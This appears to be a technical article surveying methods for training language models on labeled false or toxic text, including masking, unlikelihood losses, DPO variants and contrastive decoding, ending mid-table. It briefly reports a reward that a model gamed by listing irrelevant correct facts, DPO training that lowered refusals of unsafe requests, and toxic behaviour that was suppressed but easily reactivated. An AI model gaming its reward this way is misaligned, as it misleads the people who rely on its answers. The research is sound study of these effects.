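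Developers can also mask the label instead of the claim. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) marked training text with an invented word and compared a model that learned to predict the word with one for which the word was masked. After both models were further fine-tuned on risky advice, the one with the masked word was much safer in ordinary use. The researchers don't know why. Perhaps a model that never learns to write the word can use it only as information about the surrounding text.

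### Learning from toxic text without imitating it

Wang and colleagues combined both approaches in a method they call SLUNG, short for Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate. A classifier gives each token x_i a label l_i, which is 1 if the token is risky and 0 otherwise. The loss for a document is

−Σ [ l_i f(x_i) + (1 − l_i) ln p(x_i) ]

where p(x_i) is the token's probability given the preceding text. The second term is the ordinary loss on the safe tokens. In the masked variant, f is 0, so risky tokens add nothing. In the unlikelihood variant, f is ln(1 − p), so the model pays a penalty for predicting them. In both variants, the risky tokens stay visible when the model predicts the safe tokens after them.

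The team tested SLUNG on OLMo 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They started from a copy saved near the end of pretraining and repeated the training on the last 4 billion tokens, replacing about 5% of them with Reddit posts that the developers' toxicity filter had rejected. A classifier sorted the sentences in these posts into harmless, possibly toxic and definitely toxic. The masked variant masked both toxic groups. The unlikelihood variant penalized only the definitely toxic sentences and trained normally on the possibly toxic ones, because penalizing those too made the model slightly worse. The team ran each method three times, with a different selection of posts each time.

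They measured toxic output by having the models continue 2,000 prompts, and used linear probes to measure how well the models recognized toxicity. Both variants recognized toxicity better and produced less toxic text than a model trained normally on the same posts. These advantages remained after the team fine-tuned the models to follow instructions.

The model learns more about toxic words when it isn't trained to predict them. Wang and colleagues point out that, in the masked variant, the model's internal activations at a toxic word can lower the loss only by helping it predict the harmless words that follow, so they don't also have to help it predict the next toxic word. How someone replies to a remark often depends on whether it was an insult, so masking could favor activations that represent toxicity clearly. The probes show that the information is present in the model, but not that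 the model uses it when it answers.

The penalty seems to have made the model slightly worse at predicting harmless text that resembles the penalized text. Perplexity on harmless Reddit posts was 17.9 for the unlikelihood variant, 17.1 for the masked variant and 17.4 after ordinary training on the toxic posts. On the rest of the pretraining data, the models' perplexities were practically equal. Wang and colleagues also varied the amount of toxic text from 20 million to 320 million tokens, with one run per setting. Masking worked better than the penalty at the larger amounts.

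### Facts about authors the model can't name

The second test used TOFU, a dataset of questions and answers about invented authors. Wang and colleagues wanted the model to learn facts about the authors without writing their names, as a stand-in for learning about copyrighted material without reproducing it. They fine-tuned OLMo 1B on the answers alone, treating the names as risky tokens, and then asked it the questions.

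| Training | Answers containing a name | Fully correct | At least partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Ordinary loss | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Names masked | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Names penalized | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

Both variants learned most of what a model learns from ordinary training, but they almost never wrote a name. They usually wrote "he" or "she" instead, or left out the subject. Wang and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive to write certain tokens is enough to make a model less likely to write them.

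This conclusion needs some qualification. The masked model wrote names far less often than the original model, which had no incentive from this dataset either, so something in the training must have made names less likely. Many of the training answers contain pronouns or begin with other words, such as "Critics". Training made these words more likely, which probably made names less likely. A masked falsehood might become less likely in the same way, but only if the training text contains something else to write in its place.

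The experiment also shows a limit of masking. The model connected each name with facts such as the author's genre, although it was never trained to produce the name. If a developer masked only the central words of a false claim, the model could still connect those words with the false details around them.

### Why toxicity is an easier case

A model may learn to represent toxicity well by relying on vocabulary and tone, which are little help in recognizing a falsehood.

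In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters from scratch and tried to keep them from learning medicine, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. For some models, they masked the medical tokens. For others, they replaced those tokens with a blank marker so the model never saw them.

Linear probes could distinguish medical tokens from others almost as well in these models as in a model trained on everything. But they were much worse at distinguishing text about neurology from text about infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that the models had learned to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones, which is enough to identify medicine as a whole but not to make distinctions within it. Telling true from false is more like distinguishing topics within medicine, because true and false sentences about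 a subject use the same words.

Their results also suggest how much a model learns from masked text. To catch up with an unfiltered model, the largest models with masked medical tokens needed less than a quarter of the medical training that those with blanked-out tokens needed. They had apparently learned a good deal about medicine from words they had read but not been trained to predict. This helps a developer who wants a model to recognize false claims, but it also means that masking can't guarantee that the model learns nothing from them.

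Labeling errors are another reason to be cautious about penalties. If a classifier mistakes a true sentence for a false one, masking only removes one training example, while a penalty trains the model against a true statement. Wang and colleagues already had to limit their penalty to the sentences their toxicity classifier was surest about, and truth is harder to classify than toxicity.

### A test on false answers

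Direct tests of masking on false statements are hard to find, but *Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026) includes one. The researchers wanted to teach models to check their own answers to trivia questions and decline when unsure. For each training question, they recorded the model answering it, then answering a related question written by a larger model, then answering the original question again. A judge model checked whether the two answers to the original question agreed.

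The team kept only the examples in which a correct first answer passed this check or a wrong one failed it. Every wrong first answer was therefore marked as wrong, which makes it a labeled falsehood. The team then fine-tuned eight models with 2 to 12 billion parameters in three ways. One version trained on all the steps, another masked only the false answers, and a third masked everything up to and including the last false answer. The table shows averages over the eight models on the trivia dataset used for training.

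| Training | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 29.7% | 3.4% |
| All steps, no masking | 59.4% | 10.2% | 30.4% |
| False answers masked | 62.7% | 12.0% | 25.3% |
| Everything up to the last false answer masked | 63.0% | 12.4% | 24.6% |

In five of the eight models, both kinds of masking increased the number of wrong answers. Masking should have reduced that number if training on the false answers had led the models to assert them. Masking consistently raised the number of correct answers by making the models decline less often. When the models answered, they were right about 85% of the time without masking and 84% with it.

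Altinisik and colleagues take the extra refusals as a sign that unmasked training reinforces false content. This is compatible with the small number of wrong answers. Training on the false answers may have made the models more likely to write a wrong first answer, which the later checks then caught. The models would then give fewer correct answers and decline more often, as they did. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing how often the first answers were wrong with and without masking.

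The result may not apply to other false text. These falsehoods were the models' own mistakes, which they were already inclined to make, so leaving the false tokens unmasked taught them less than a new false claim would have. The verdict also came soon after each false answer, in a fixed format that the models used again during the test. A more direct test of labeled falsehoods would train one copy of a model with the ordinary loss, a second with the false claims masked and a third with the false claims penalized, all on the same fact-checks. Researchers could then ask each copy about those claims, and about similar true ones, with no fact-check in the prompt.

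## Learning from pairs of true and false answers

Penalizing one false answer makes every other answer more likely, including other false ones. Preference training reduces this problem by using two answers to the same question, one marked as better. When the better answer is true and the worse one is false, the worse answer is a labeled falsehood. The label determines whether training pushes each answer's probability up or down, so the model can't learn to disregard it as it could a disclaimer in the text.

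### What a pair adds

One question in ARC, a test of grade-school science, asks which substance is a compound. The right answer is "table salt", and one wrong answer is "salt water". A model trained only to avoid "salt water" could learn to write "salt" less often or to avoid two-word answers, either of which would also make "table salt" less likely. When the model is trained on both answers, the push toward the true one largely cancels the push away from the false one wherever the two are alike, so training acts mainly on their differences.

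The true and false answers in a dataset may also differ in ways other than truth. If the true ones are shorter or more formal, the model can learn to prefer short or formal answers.

Models can also learn from mistakes without any change to their weights. In *No Need for Explanations*, Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues put incorrect answers in models' prompts. The models did better at mathematical reasoning when the prompts didn't explain the errors, apparently because the models could infer what was wrong on their own.

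### Direct preference optimization

Most of the research on such pairs uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It compares the model in training with a fixed copy of the original, called the reference. If P is the probability that the model gives to an answer and P_ref is the reference's probability, DPO calculates

m = ln [P(true) / P_ref(true)] − ln [P(false) / P_ref(false)]

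and the loss is

−ln σ(βm), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The quantity m measures how far training has shifted the model toward the true answer relative to the false one. The constant β controls how far the model can move from the reference.

In the three-answer example from the previous section, the true answer has a probability of 0.30, the paired false answer 0.50 and a second false answer 0.20. With β = 1, m starts at 0 and the loss at 0.69. If training doubles the true answer's probability to 0.60 and halves the paired false answer's to 0.25, m rises to ln 4 and the loss falls to 0.22.

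If each answer is a single token, one training step on the scores raises the true answer's score, lowers the paired falsehood's score by the same amount, and leaves all other scores unchanged. The table compares a step of size 1 with the earlier result for the unlikelihood loss.

| Loss | True answer | Paired false answer | Second false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
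| Unlikelihood on the false answer | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| DPO on the pair | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

With DPO, the true answer gains almost all the probability that the paired falsehood loses. DPO also scales each pair's gradient by σ(−βm), which shrinks as the model learns to separate the two answers.

### One adapter for truth and one for falsehood

DPO makes it hard to measure how much the false answers contribute, because every pair contains both a true answer and a false one. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, separated the two by training two adapters (small sets of added weights) on the same base model. They trained one to give correct answers to multiple-choice questions and the other to give wrong ones. Both used the ordinary loss, computed only on the answer.

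To choose among the options for a new question, they scored each option by the difference between the two log-likelihoods:

ln P_correct(answer | question) − ln P_wrong(answer | question)

Suppose the first adapter gives "table salt" a log-likelihood of −2.0 and "salt water" −1.8, so by itself it would choose the wrong answer, "salt water". If the second adapter gives them −3.0 and −1.2, subtracting its values from the first adapter's leaves 1.0 for "table salt" and −0.6 for "salt water", and the combined score favors "table salt".

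The researchers trained models on up to 6,615 ARC questions and tested them on 1,172 others, putting 25 solved examples before each test question. They repeated the experiment on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short description. The table shows the share of questions each model got right.

| Model | Test | Before training | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
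|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | ARC | 60.0% | 66.3% | 81.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | ARC | 63.7% | 64.1% | 80.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | ARC | 52.2% | 54.9% | 73.2% |
| Mistral-7B | HellaSwag | 83.2% | 84.7% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | HellaSwag | 84.6% | 83.6% | 95.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | HellaSwag | 73.1% | 72.5% | 90.7% |

Most of the improvement on ARC came suddenly. Training on 128 wrong answers instead of 64 added nearly 15 percentage points for Mistral-7B, while doubling the number of correct answers added less than one point on average. A few hundred wrong answers can't contain much information about the test questions, so Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the model already had the knowledge but also gave high probability to other plausible answers.

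They then replaced the first adapter with the untrained base model, so that all the fine-tuning used wrong answers. Accuracy followed a similar curve and still ended well above the result for correct answers alone. The gain therefore doesn't depend on training with more true answers, although the 25 examples in the prompt did show the model correct answers.

Training the second adapter raised the likelihood it gave to wrong answers on new questions and lowered the likelihood it gave to right ones, even though it had never trained on a right answer. It is useful only because of the subtraction, and a developer who deployed it alone would have a less truthful model. The method also only ranks answers that someone else supplies, so it improves the recognition of true answers rather than the answers a model gives. Hamdan and Yuret suggest using it to evaluate answers or detect made-up ones.

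### Truth or the style of wrong options

The second adapter might have learned what is false, or only what the wrong options in a test tend to look like. To find out which wrong answers helped, Hamdan and Yuret trained it on three kinds:

- wrong options for the same question, such as "salt water"
- wrong options from other ARC questions, such as "reduce the energy requirements"
- text from an unrelated test, such as "is playing the piano"

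Wrong options for the same question helped most. This fits Patrick Winston's 1970 idea in machine learning that a learner gains most from near misses, which are wrong examples that are almost right. But even unrelated text brought accuracy to about 70%, above the 66.3% from training on correct answers alone.

That last result can't come from learning which scientific claims are false. A possible explanation is that an adapter trained on irrelevant answers learns to ignore the question, so its log-likelihood mostly reflects how common an answer is as text. Subtracting it would then remove the model's preference for common phrases and leave a measure of how much the question raises the answer's likelihood.

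Plausible wrong answers added roughly another 11 points. Style alone is unlikely to explain this, because wrong options from other ARC questions had the same style and helped less. The adapter could still have learned how test writers make a wrong option tempting for a given question, for example by reusing a word from it.

The HellaSwag results are weaker evidence about truth. A language model generated the test's wrong endings, while people wrote the right ones, so an adapter could do well by learning to recognize machine-written endings.

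Researchers could test the style explanation by giving the adapters the answer options without the questions, as Chandak and colleagues did with TruthfulQA. They could also train the second adapter on one test and use it on another written by different people. Hamdan and Yuret trained separate adapters for each test.

### Subtracting a false model while writing

Contrastive decoding applies a similar subtraction to every token as a model writes, so it can produce text. In a version called Induce-then-Contrast Decoding, developers train a second model to hallucinate, meaning to make up false statements. They then compute each token's score as

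original model's score − β × false model's score

When the false model gives a token a high probability, that token becomes less likely in the final text. The formula could also favor nonsense to which the false model gives an extremely low probability, so the method chooses only from tokens that the original model already scores highly.

Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *DHI* that a false model trained on a narrow set of errors mostly reproduces those errors, so subtracting it corrects little else. They instead train their false model on correct answers, and weaken or remove the training signal on the words that contain the fact. They describe the loss on those words as negative, but their published formula only reduces it and never takes it below zero, so their method is closer to loss masking than to a penalty.

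They tested several methods on TruthfulQA using Llama 2 models. The table gives the average of three multiple-choice scores.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| 7B chat model alone | 40.1 |
| 70B chat model alone | 42.2 |
| 70B chat model, subtracting the 7B chat model | 42.2 |
| 7B chat model, contrasting its own layers | 41.1 |
| DHI | 53.2 |

Subtracting a smaller ordinary model left the 70B model's average unchanged. This suggests that the gain from DHI depends on training the second model to be wrong, not just on subtracting a weaker one.

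The method in the fourth row, *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), needs no false training data. It contrasts the predictions of a model's later layers with those of its earlier ones. The paper reported gains of 12 to 17 points on TruthfulQA for an earlier family of Llama models, compared with one point in this table. The difference shows how much such comparisons depend on the model and the scoring.

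These are multiple-choice scores, so they share TruthfulQA's weaknesses. Running a second model alongside the first also makes every answer more expensive.

### Preference training for factual answers

DPO builds the comparison into a single model, which can then write normally. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) used DPO to reduce errors in short biographies and medical answers. They had a model write ten biographies of the same person, split each biography into claims, and automatically checked the claims against Wikipedia. In each pair of biographies, they marked the one with the larger share of supported claims as better.

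Biographies from an ordinarily fine-tuned Llama 2 7B contained an average of 12.2 correct and 5.2 incorrect facts. After DPO, they contained 17.1 correct and 2.0 incorrect facts, so the gain in accuracy didn't come simply from writing less. Human checkers confirmed a large gain for the older Llama 1, whose share of correct facts rose from 58% to 85%.

The style of the answers also changed. GPT-4 judged Llama 1 less conversational after training in 77.5% of 40 comparisons. This could be a side effect of stating facts more directly, but the true answers in the training pairs may also have been consistently less conversational than the false ones.

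In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) showed that training can go badly wrong when the better answers differ from the worse ones in something besides truth. To get truer biographies than Llama 2 7B could write alone, they gave the model access to retrieved documents. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer these biographies to the ones it wrote without the documents.

| Source of biographies | Facts correct | Errors per biography |
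|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 39.1% | 22.0 |
| The same model with retrieved documents | 55.4% | 15.9 |
| After DPO, with both answers from the model itself | 41.6% | 20.7 |
| After DPO, with retrieved answers preferred to its own | 23.5% | 34.9 |

The retrieved answers were more accurate, but training on them made the model much less accurate. According to the researchers, these answers contained facts the model didn't know, so it learned to state unfamiliar details and had to make them up when it no longer had the documents. The same could happen with correction pairs if the fact-checks are full of details the model never learned.

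Ordinary preference data can also favor falsehoods, because raters sometimes prefer a confident wrong answer to a short correct one. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called F-DPO to correct this. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to label both answers in each pair as factual or hallucinated, and swapped the preference if only the rejected answer was factual. They also added false versions of factual answers, written by a language model told to insert plausible errors. The final dataset had 45,000 pairs.

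For pairs that differ in factuality, F-DPO subtracts a constant λ from m, so the loss becomes −ln σ(β(m − λ)). With the researchers' main setting of λ = 100 and a common choice of β = 0.1, these pairs push the model at almost full strength until m nears 100. In ordinary DPO, the push starts at half strength and fades as m grows. F-DPO therefore gives factuality much more influence than the other qualities in the preference data.

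The table shows hallucination rates, meaning the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
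| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Ordinary DPO made five of the seven models hallucinate more. F-DPO did better than ordinary DPO in every model, and better than no training in all but the smallest Gemma. Some of its advantage came from correcting the labels. On Qwen2.5-14B, swapping the wrongly ordered pairs cut ordinary DPO's hallucination rate from 8.0% to 3.6%.

GPT-4o-mini both labeled the training data and judged the results, so the models may have learned some of its mistakes and preferences. Its ratings agreed well with human ratings on a sample (correlation 0.8), but that doesn't rule out the problem.

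Long answers usually mix true and false sentences, so training a model to prefer one whole answer over another also rewards the errors in the preferred answer and penalizes the true sentences in the other. *Mask-DPO* (2025) avoids this by training only on the correct sentences of the better answer and the incorrect sentences of the worse one. The method requires a label for every sentence.

*Only Say What You Know* (2026) criticizes existing factuality training more generally. It argues that models carry everything from their intermediate reasoning into the final answer, when they should include only what they have good reason to trust.

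### How much the false answers add

Preference training uses both true and false answers, so a gain over the original model could come from either. Three of these papers also trained a model on the better answers alone.

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B to reason before writing long answers to factual questions. They first fine-tuned it on the most accurate of ten answers to each of 3,000 questions. They then used DPO to train it on about 3,700 pairs of answers to new questions, with one answer in each pair more accurate than the other. They tested the model after each stage on six sets of questions, measuring the share of its claims that a web search supported.

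| Research team | Measure | Before training | Better answers only | With false or worse answers too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamdan and Yuret | ARC, Mistral-7B | 60.0% | 66.3% | 81.2% |
| Chen, Kulikov and colleagues | Supported claims | 45.0% | 55.9% | 67.8% |
| Chaduvula and colleagues | TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0% | 39.3% | 56.1% |

Including the false answers gave better results in all three comparisons. The model in the last row trained on factual answers first and then on pairs. A model trained on the pairs alone scored 58.5%, so training on factual answers first didn't help. Ordinary DPO alone scored 47.2%, which suggests that pairs help only when their labels reflect which answer is true.

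The results on ARC and TruthfulQA may exaggerate how much the training improves what models assert, because multiple-choice scoring, much like the training, compares the probabilities of true and false answers. When Chaduvula and colleagues compared the models' free-form answers with TruthfulQA's reference answers, the ranking reversed. The model trained only on factual answers shared the most wording with the references, and the F-DPO models shared less. Shared wording is a poor measure of truth, so this doesn't show that F-DPO made the answers less truthful, but it leaves the size of the gain uncertain.

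The results for long answers are better evidence about what the model asserts. Training on the most accurate answers alone made the model write less, and the average number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5, then rose to 25.7 after DPO. However, the DPO stage also added questions and accurate answers to the training data, and no control model was trained on those accurate answers without the inaccurate ones. Some of the 12-point gain may therefore come from the added accurate answers.

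Despite the gain, GPT-4o preferred the DPO model's answers to the original model's only 37.8% of the time. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had already restricted the pairs to answers of similar length, because accurate answers tend to be shorter and the model would otherwise learn to write very little.

The researchers then tried reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote new answers during training and received a reward for each. An early version of the reward favored correct facts even when they were irrelevant. Asked who Leon Wildes was, the model answered that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. When the reward also required answers to be better overall than the original model's, the share of supported claims reached 68.1% and GPT-4o preferred the new answers 54.4% of the time. This method also learns from worse answers, because it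 compares each answer's reward with the average for the same question.

### When the true answer becomes less likely too

The DPO loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two answers change relative to each other. In the earlier example with three answers, suppose training lowers the probability of the true answer from 0.30 to 0.20 and that of the paired falsehood from 0.50 to 0.05. The second falsehood then rises from 0.20 to 0.75. The loss is 0.14, lower than the 0.22 when the true answer's probability doubled.

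In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this fall in the better answer's probability "likelihood displacement". They produced it with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" became much more likely.

A step that acted on the scores alone would not do this, as the earlier table shows. In a real model, each token's score is the product of an internal activation vector and a vector for that token, and training also changes the activations. Suppose, as a simplification, that one number represents how negative a word is, with "Yes" at −1, "No" at 1 and "Never" at 2. Preferring "No" to "Never" moves the activation by an amount proportional to 1 − 2 = −1. A step of this size changes the scores as follows:

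- "No": 1 × (−1) = −1
- "Never": 2 × (−1) = −2
- "Yes": (−1) × (−1) = +1

Training has made "No" more likely relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but it has also moved the model toward "Yes". The most important property "No" and "Never" share is that both are negative, and training has made the model less likely to give a negative answer.

The same thing happened with longer answers. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests more often, but its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers in the pair were refusals, so the training often lowered the probability of one refusal in favor of another.

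For factual questions, the equivalent danger is that the model starts giving a third answer that is also false, instead of the true answer or the paired falsehood. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that both answers in a pair can become less likely on test data as well as on training data. Researchers who use factual pairs should therefore report both the probability of the true answer and its margin over the false one.

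Razin and colleagues developed a score to identify the pairs that cause the problem. Let s₊ be the sum of the model's internal activation vectors across the better answer, and s₋ the same sum for the worse one. The score is

s₊ · s₋ − |s₊|²

Pairs with higher scores caused more displacement, but the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other didn't predict it. High scores were common when the worse answer was longer than the better one, which could be a problem for factual pairs. Chaduvula and colleagues give the example of a rater who prefers a full sentence naming Sydney as Australia's capital to the single word "Canberra". Correcting the label produces a pair with a short true answer and a long false one.

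The researchers compared three remedies in their experiments on refusals:

- Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, adjusted for length, prevented the drop and raised refusal rates the most.
- Adding the ordinary loss on the better answer also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less.
- Using responses from a variety of models, with labels from human raters, avoided displacement.

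The first remedy doesn't necessarily conflict with Hamdan and Yuret's finding that near misses teach the most. They trained two adapters separately with the ordinary loss, so one adapter could not lower the probability of the other's answers. Their near misses also differed from the correct answers in truth, while the two answers in each harmful pair of refusals didn't differ in the quality that the training was meant to improve. It is still unclear whether factual near misses cause displacement in DPO. Researchers could test this by training on pairs that differ in only one fact and tracking the probability of all the plausible answers.

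### Unlearned or suppressed

A model that stops stating a falsehood may still contain it. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make a small GPT-2 model write less toxic text, then examined its weights. The components that promoted toxic words had barely changed. The model had learned to avoid activating them, and the researchers could easily reactivate them. False claims may work differently, but the result shows that a model can write very differently without losing what it learned earlier.

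Preference training might teach a model the falsehoods it is meant to reject. *LLMs sometimes generate purely negatively reinforced text* describes an experiment in which certain passwords appeared only as the worse answer in DPO pairs. To give those particular passwords a very low probability, the model had to memorize them. Further training rewarded the model for writing some of the passwords after a different prefix. With that prefix, it also wrote others that it had only been trained to avoid. The model did this only when the experimenter froze half of the network during the DPO stage, so it may not happen in ordinary training.

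The risk of teaching a model falsehoods this way is probably greatest when they are obscure or invented, because the model has usually learned common myths already. A developer could test for this by inventing false claims, using them only as the worse answers in preference training, and then fine-tuning the model to repeat half of them. If the model also began to state the other half, the preference training would have taught it those claims while teaching it not to state them.

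## What a mixture of true and false text teaches

Preference training depends on someone marking one answer as better, but most of the text that models learn from isn't marked this way. A model could still learn to separate truth from falsehood if false statements tend to appear together. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax probably makes more false claims than an average page. A model that can classify the hoax claim as false can better predict the rest of the page.

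### How one false statement predicts another

Suppose that 80% of documents are fairly reliable, with 5% of their statements false, and the other 20% are unreliable, with 60% false. Before the model has read anything in a document, the chance that a statement is false is

0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.16

Unreliable documents account for 0.12 of that 0.16. After one false statement, the chance that the document is unreliable therefore rises from 20% to 0.12 / 0.16, or 75%. The chance that the next statement is false becomes

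0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.05 ≈ 0.46

The table extends the calculation, assuming that statements within a document are otherwise independent.

| What the model has read | Chance that the document is unreliable | Chance that the next statement is false |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 16% |
| One true statement | 10% | 10% |
| One false statement | 75% | 46% |
| Two false statements | 97% | 59% |

False statements tend to occur together in the same documents, so a model that tracks how accurate a document has been has a lower loss than one that treats each statement separately. To do this, the model must detect that a statement is false, usually by comparing it with what it learned from other documents. Training therefore rewards the model for recognizing falsehoods, but not for avoiding asserting them. After one falsehood in a document, the model lowers its loss by assigning a higher probability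 to further falsehoods.

The incentive depends on whether falsehoods cluster in particular documents, not just on how many there are. If 16% of the statements in every document were false, finding one false statement would not help predict whether the next was false.

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) call this idea the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. To check it on real text, they counted 71,274 mentions of events in 2,913 articles. About 2.1% were labeled "certainly false", and two mentions from the same article both had that label about twice as often as chance would predict.

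This is weak evidence about false claims because of how the dataset defines "false". In *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), annotators judged each event from the text alone. A mention counts as false if the article presents the event as something that did not happen. An accurate report that a planned strike never took place would count as false, but a confident account of a faked moon landing would not. By this measure, a good fact-check could look like a cluster of falsehoods. The hypothesis is still plausible, but the strength of the clustering in real training data is unknown.

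### A small model that learns the distinction

Ravfogel and colleagues then built a simple model to show how the distinction could arise. Each training example contains two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are random.

If there are many possible attributes, a model that has memorized the facts but ignores the first pair gives the correct second attribute a probability of about ρ. Compared with a model that knows whether the example is true, its loss is higher by −ln ρ on true examples and by −ln(1 − ρ) on false ones. The average difference is

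−ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

Telling true examples from false ones can reduce the model's average loss by at most 0.69 nats per example when half of the examples are true and 0.056 nats when 99% are, so the model has only a small incentive to detect rare falsehoods.

The model is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with a single attention layer that combines information from earlier tokens. A normalization step then rescales the activation vector to a fixed length. During training, the model learns to add the attribute it predicts for a subject and subtract the one that actually appears. The two largely cancel if they match, but both remain if they differ, which makes the vector longer before normalization.

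In a simplified case with all the learned coefficients set to 1, the vector has length √2 after a true pair and √3 after a false one. Normalization divides the vector by its length, so a component that was 1 in both cases becomes 0.71 after a true pair and 0.58 after a false one. A linear probe can detect this difference. The rescaling also makes the model more confident about the second fact when the first was true.

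To study how this develops, the researchers trained a version in which all the weights could change, with 512 subjects and 99% true examples. It memorized the facts within 1,000 batches of 128 examples, but it then still predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty in false examples. A linear probe could separate true examples from false ones only after about 7,500 batches, around when the model became less confident after a false pair.

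The separation still appeared when only one example in a thousand was false, though it took longer. It did not appear when all the examples were true. But in these data a false first attribute always came with a random second one, which is a stronger signal than real text gives.

The same two phases occurred in small transformers trained on pairs of English sentences that were either both true or both false. The researchers trained each model on only one kind of fact, such as where people work, so the experiment can't show whether a model would learn one general distinction between true and false or a separate one for each kind of fact.

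### Checks in pretrained models

For a more realistic test, Ravfogel and colleagues examined copies of Pythia 6.9B saved at different points in its pretraining. They had each copy complete a factual statement that followed other statements, either all true or all false. They then used a linear probe to classify, from the model's activations, whether the earlier statements were true or false. In the table, a probe score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Extra uncertainty is the increase, after false statements, in the entropy of the model's prediction, which measures how spread out its probabilities are.

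| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe score | Extra uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 40,000 | 73% | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 | 0.52 |

The phases overlapped more in Pythia than in the small model, perhaps because its training kept introducing new facts. Pythia's uncertainty after false statements kept growing when its knowledge had nearly leveled off. The researchers found no evidence that normalization produced the separation in Pythia, so their mechanism is only one way the separation could arise.

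Another test gave Llama 3 8B sentences about which languages people speak. The model assigned the correct answer about 4.5 times as much probability after two true sentences as after two false ones. When the researchers shifted its activations in the direction from false statements to true ones, the correct answer became more likely even after false sentences. These results fit the hypothesis, but language models also continue other patterns in their prompts. After two sentences that match people with the wrong languages, a model might produce a third mismatch without having learned that falsehoods cluster in ordinary text.

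In all of this work, the model represents a statement as true if it agrees with what appeared most often in the training data. If seven out of ten documents say that knuckle cracking causes arthritis, the model could represent the myth as true and its correction as false.

### Truthful and untruthful sources

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, offer an earlier explanation based on sources rather than statements. They suggest that truthful sources resemble each other, for example in their formal style or in the facts they agree on. A model could learn these shared features as a "persona" and then predict that a source with the same features will be truthful, even about a subject the model has never seen that source discuss.

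They tested the idea with small transformers trained on equations, each preceded by a token naming its source. Every operator had a true and a false meaning. For example, if "op" truly meant addition and its false meaning was subtraction, "3 op 2" would equal 5 under the true meaning and 1 under the false one. Truthful sources used the true meaning at least 80% of the time, and untruthful ones at most 20%.

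In one experiment, the training data included one group of three sources that used all four operators and a second group of four sources that used only three. The researchers then asked the model how the sources in the second group would use the missing operator. When two sources in the first group were truthful about everything and the third about nothing, the model predicted true answers for the most truthful source in the second group and false answers for the least truthful.

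When each fully observed source was instead truthful about a different pair of operators, the model mostly predicted false answers, even for the most truthful new source. The observed source most similar to that new source was wrong about the missing operator. The training data still contained true answers for every operator, but no group of sources was truthful throughout.

The model had also learned the false answers. When it completed an equation for the most truthful new source, linear probes could recover the true answer in 100% of cases and the false one in 79%. A control probe for the answer to an unrelated operation succeeded at most 46% of the time. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the model works out both answers and then chooses the one that fits the source. If large models do the same, fine-tuning could make them more truthful by changing which answer they choose, without teaching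 them new facts.

To see whether truthfulness spreads between subjects in a larger model, the researchers fine-tuned versions of the 2023 chatbot Alpaca on either true or false answers to TruthfulQA questions. They tested these versions on 164 other TruthfulQA questions and 83 questions from another source about misconceptions. As controls, they trained two more versions on ordinary question sets of the same size. The table shows the share of truthful answers.

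| Fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Other misconceptions, human judges |
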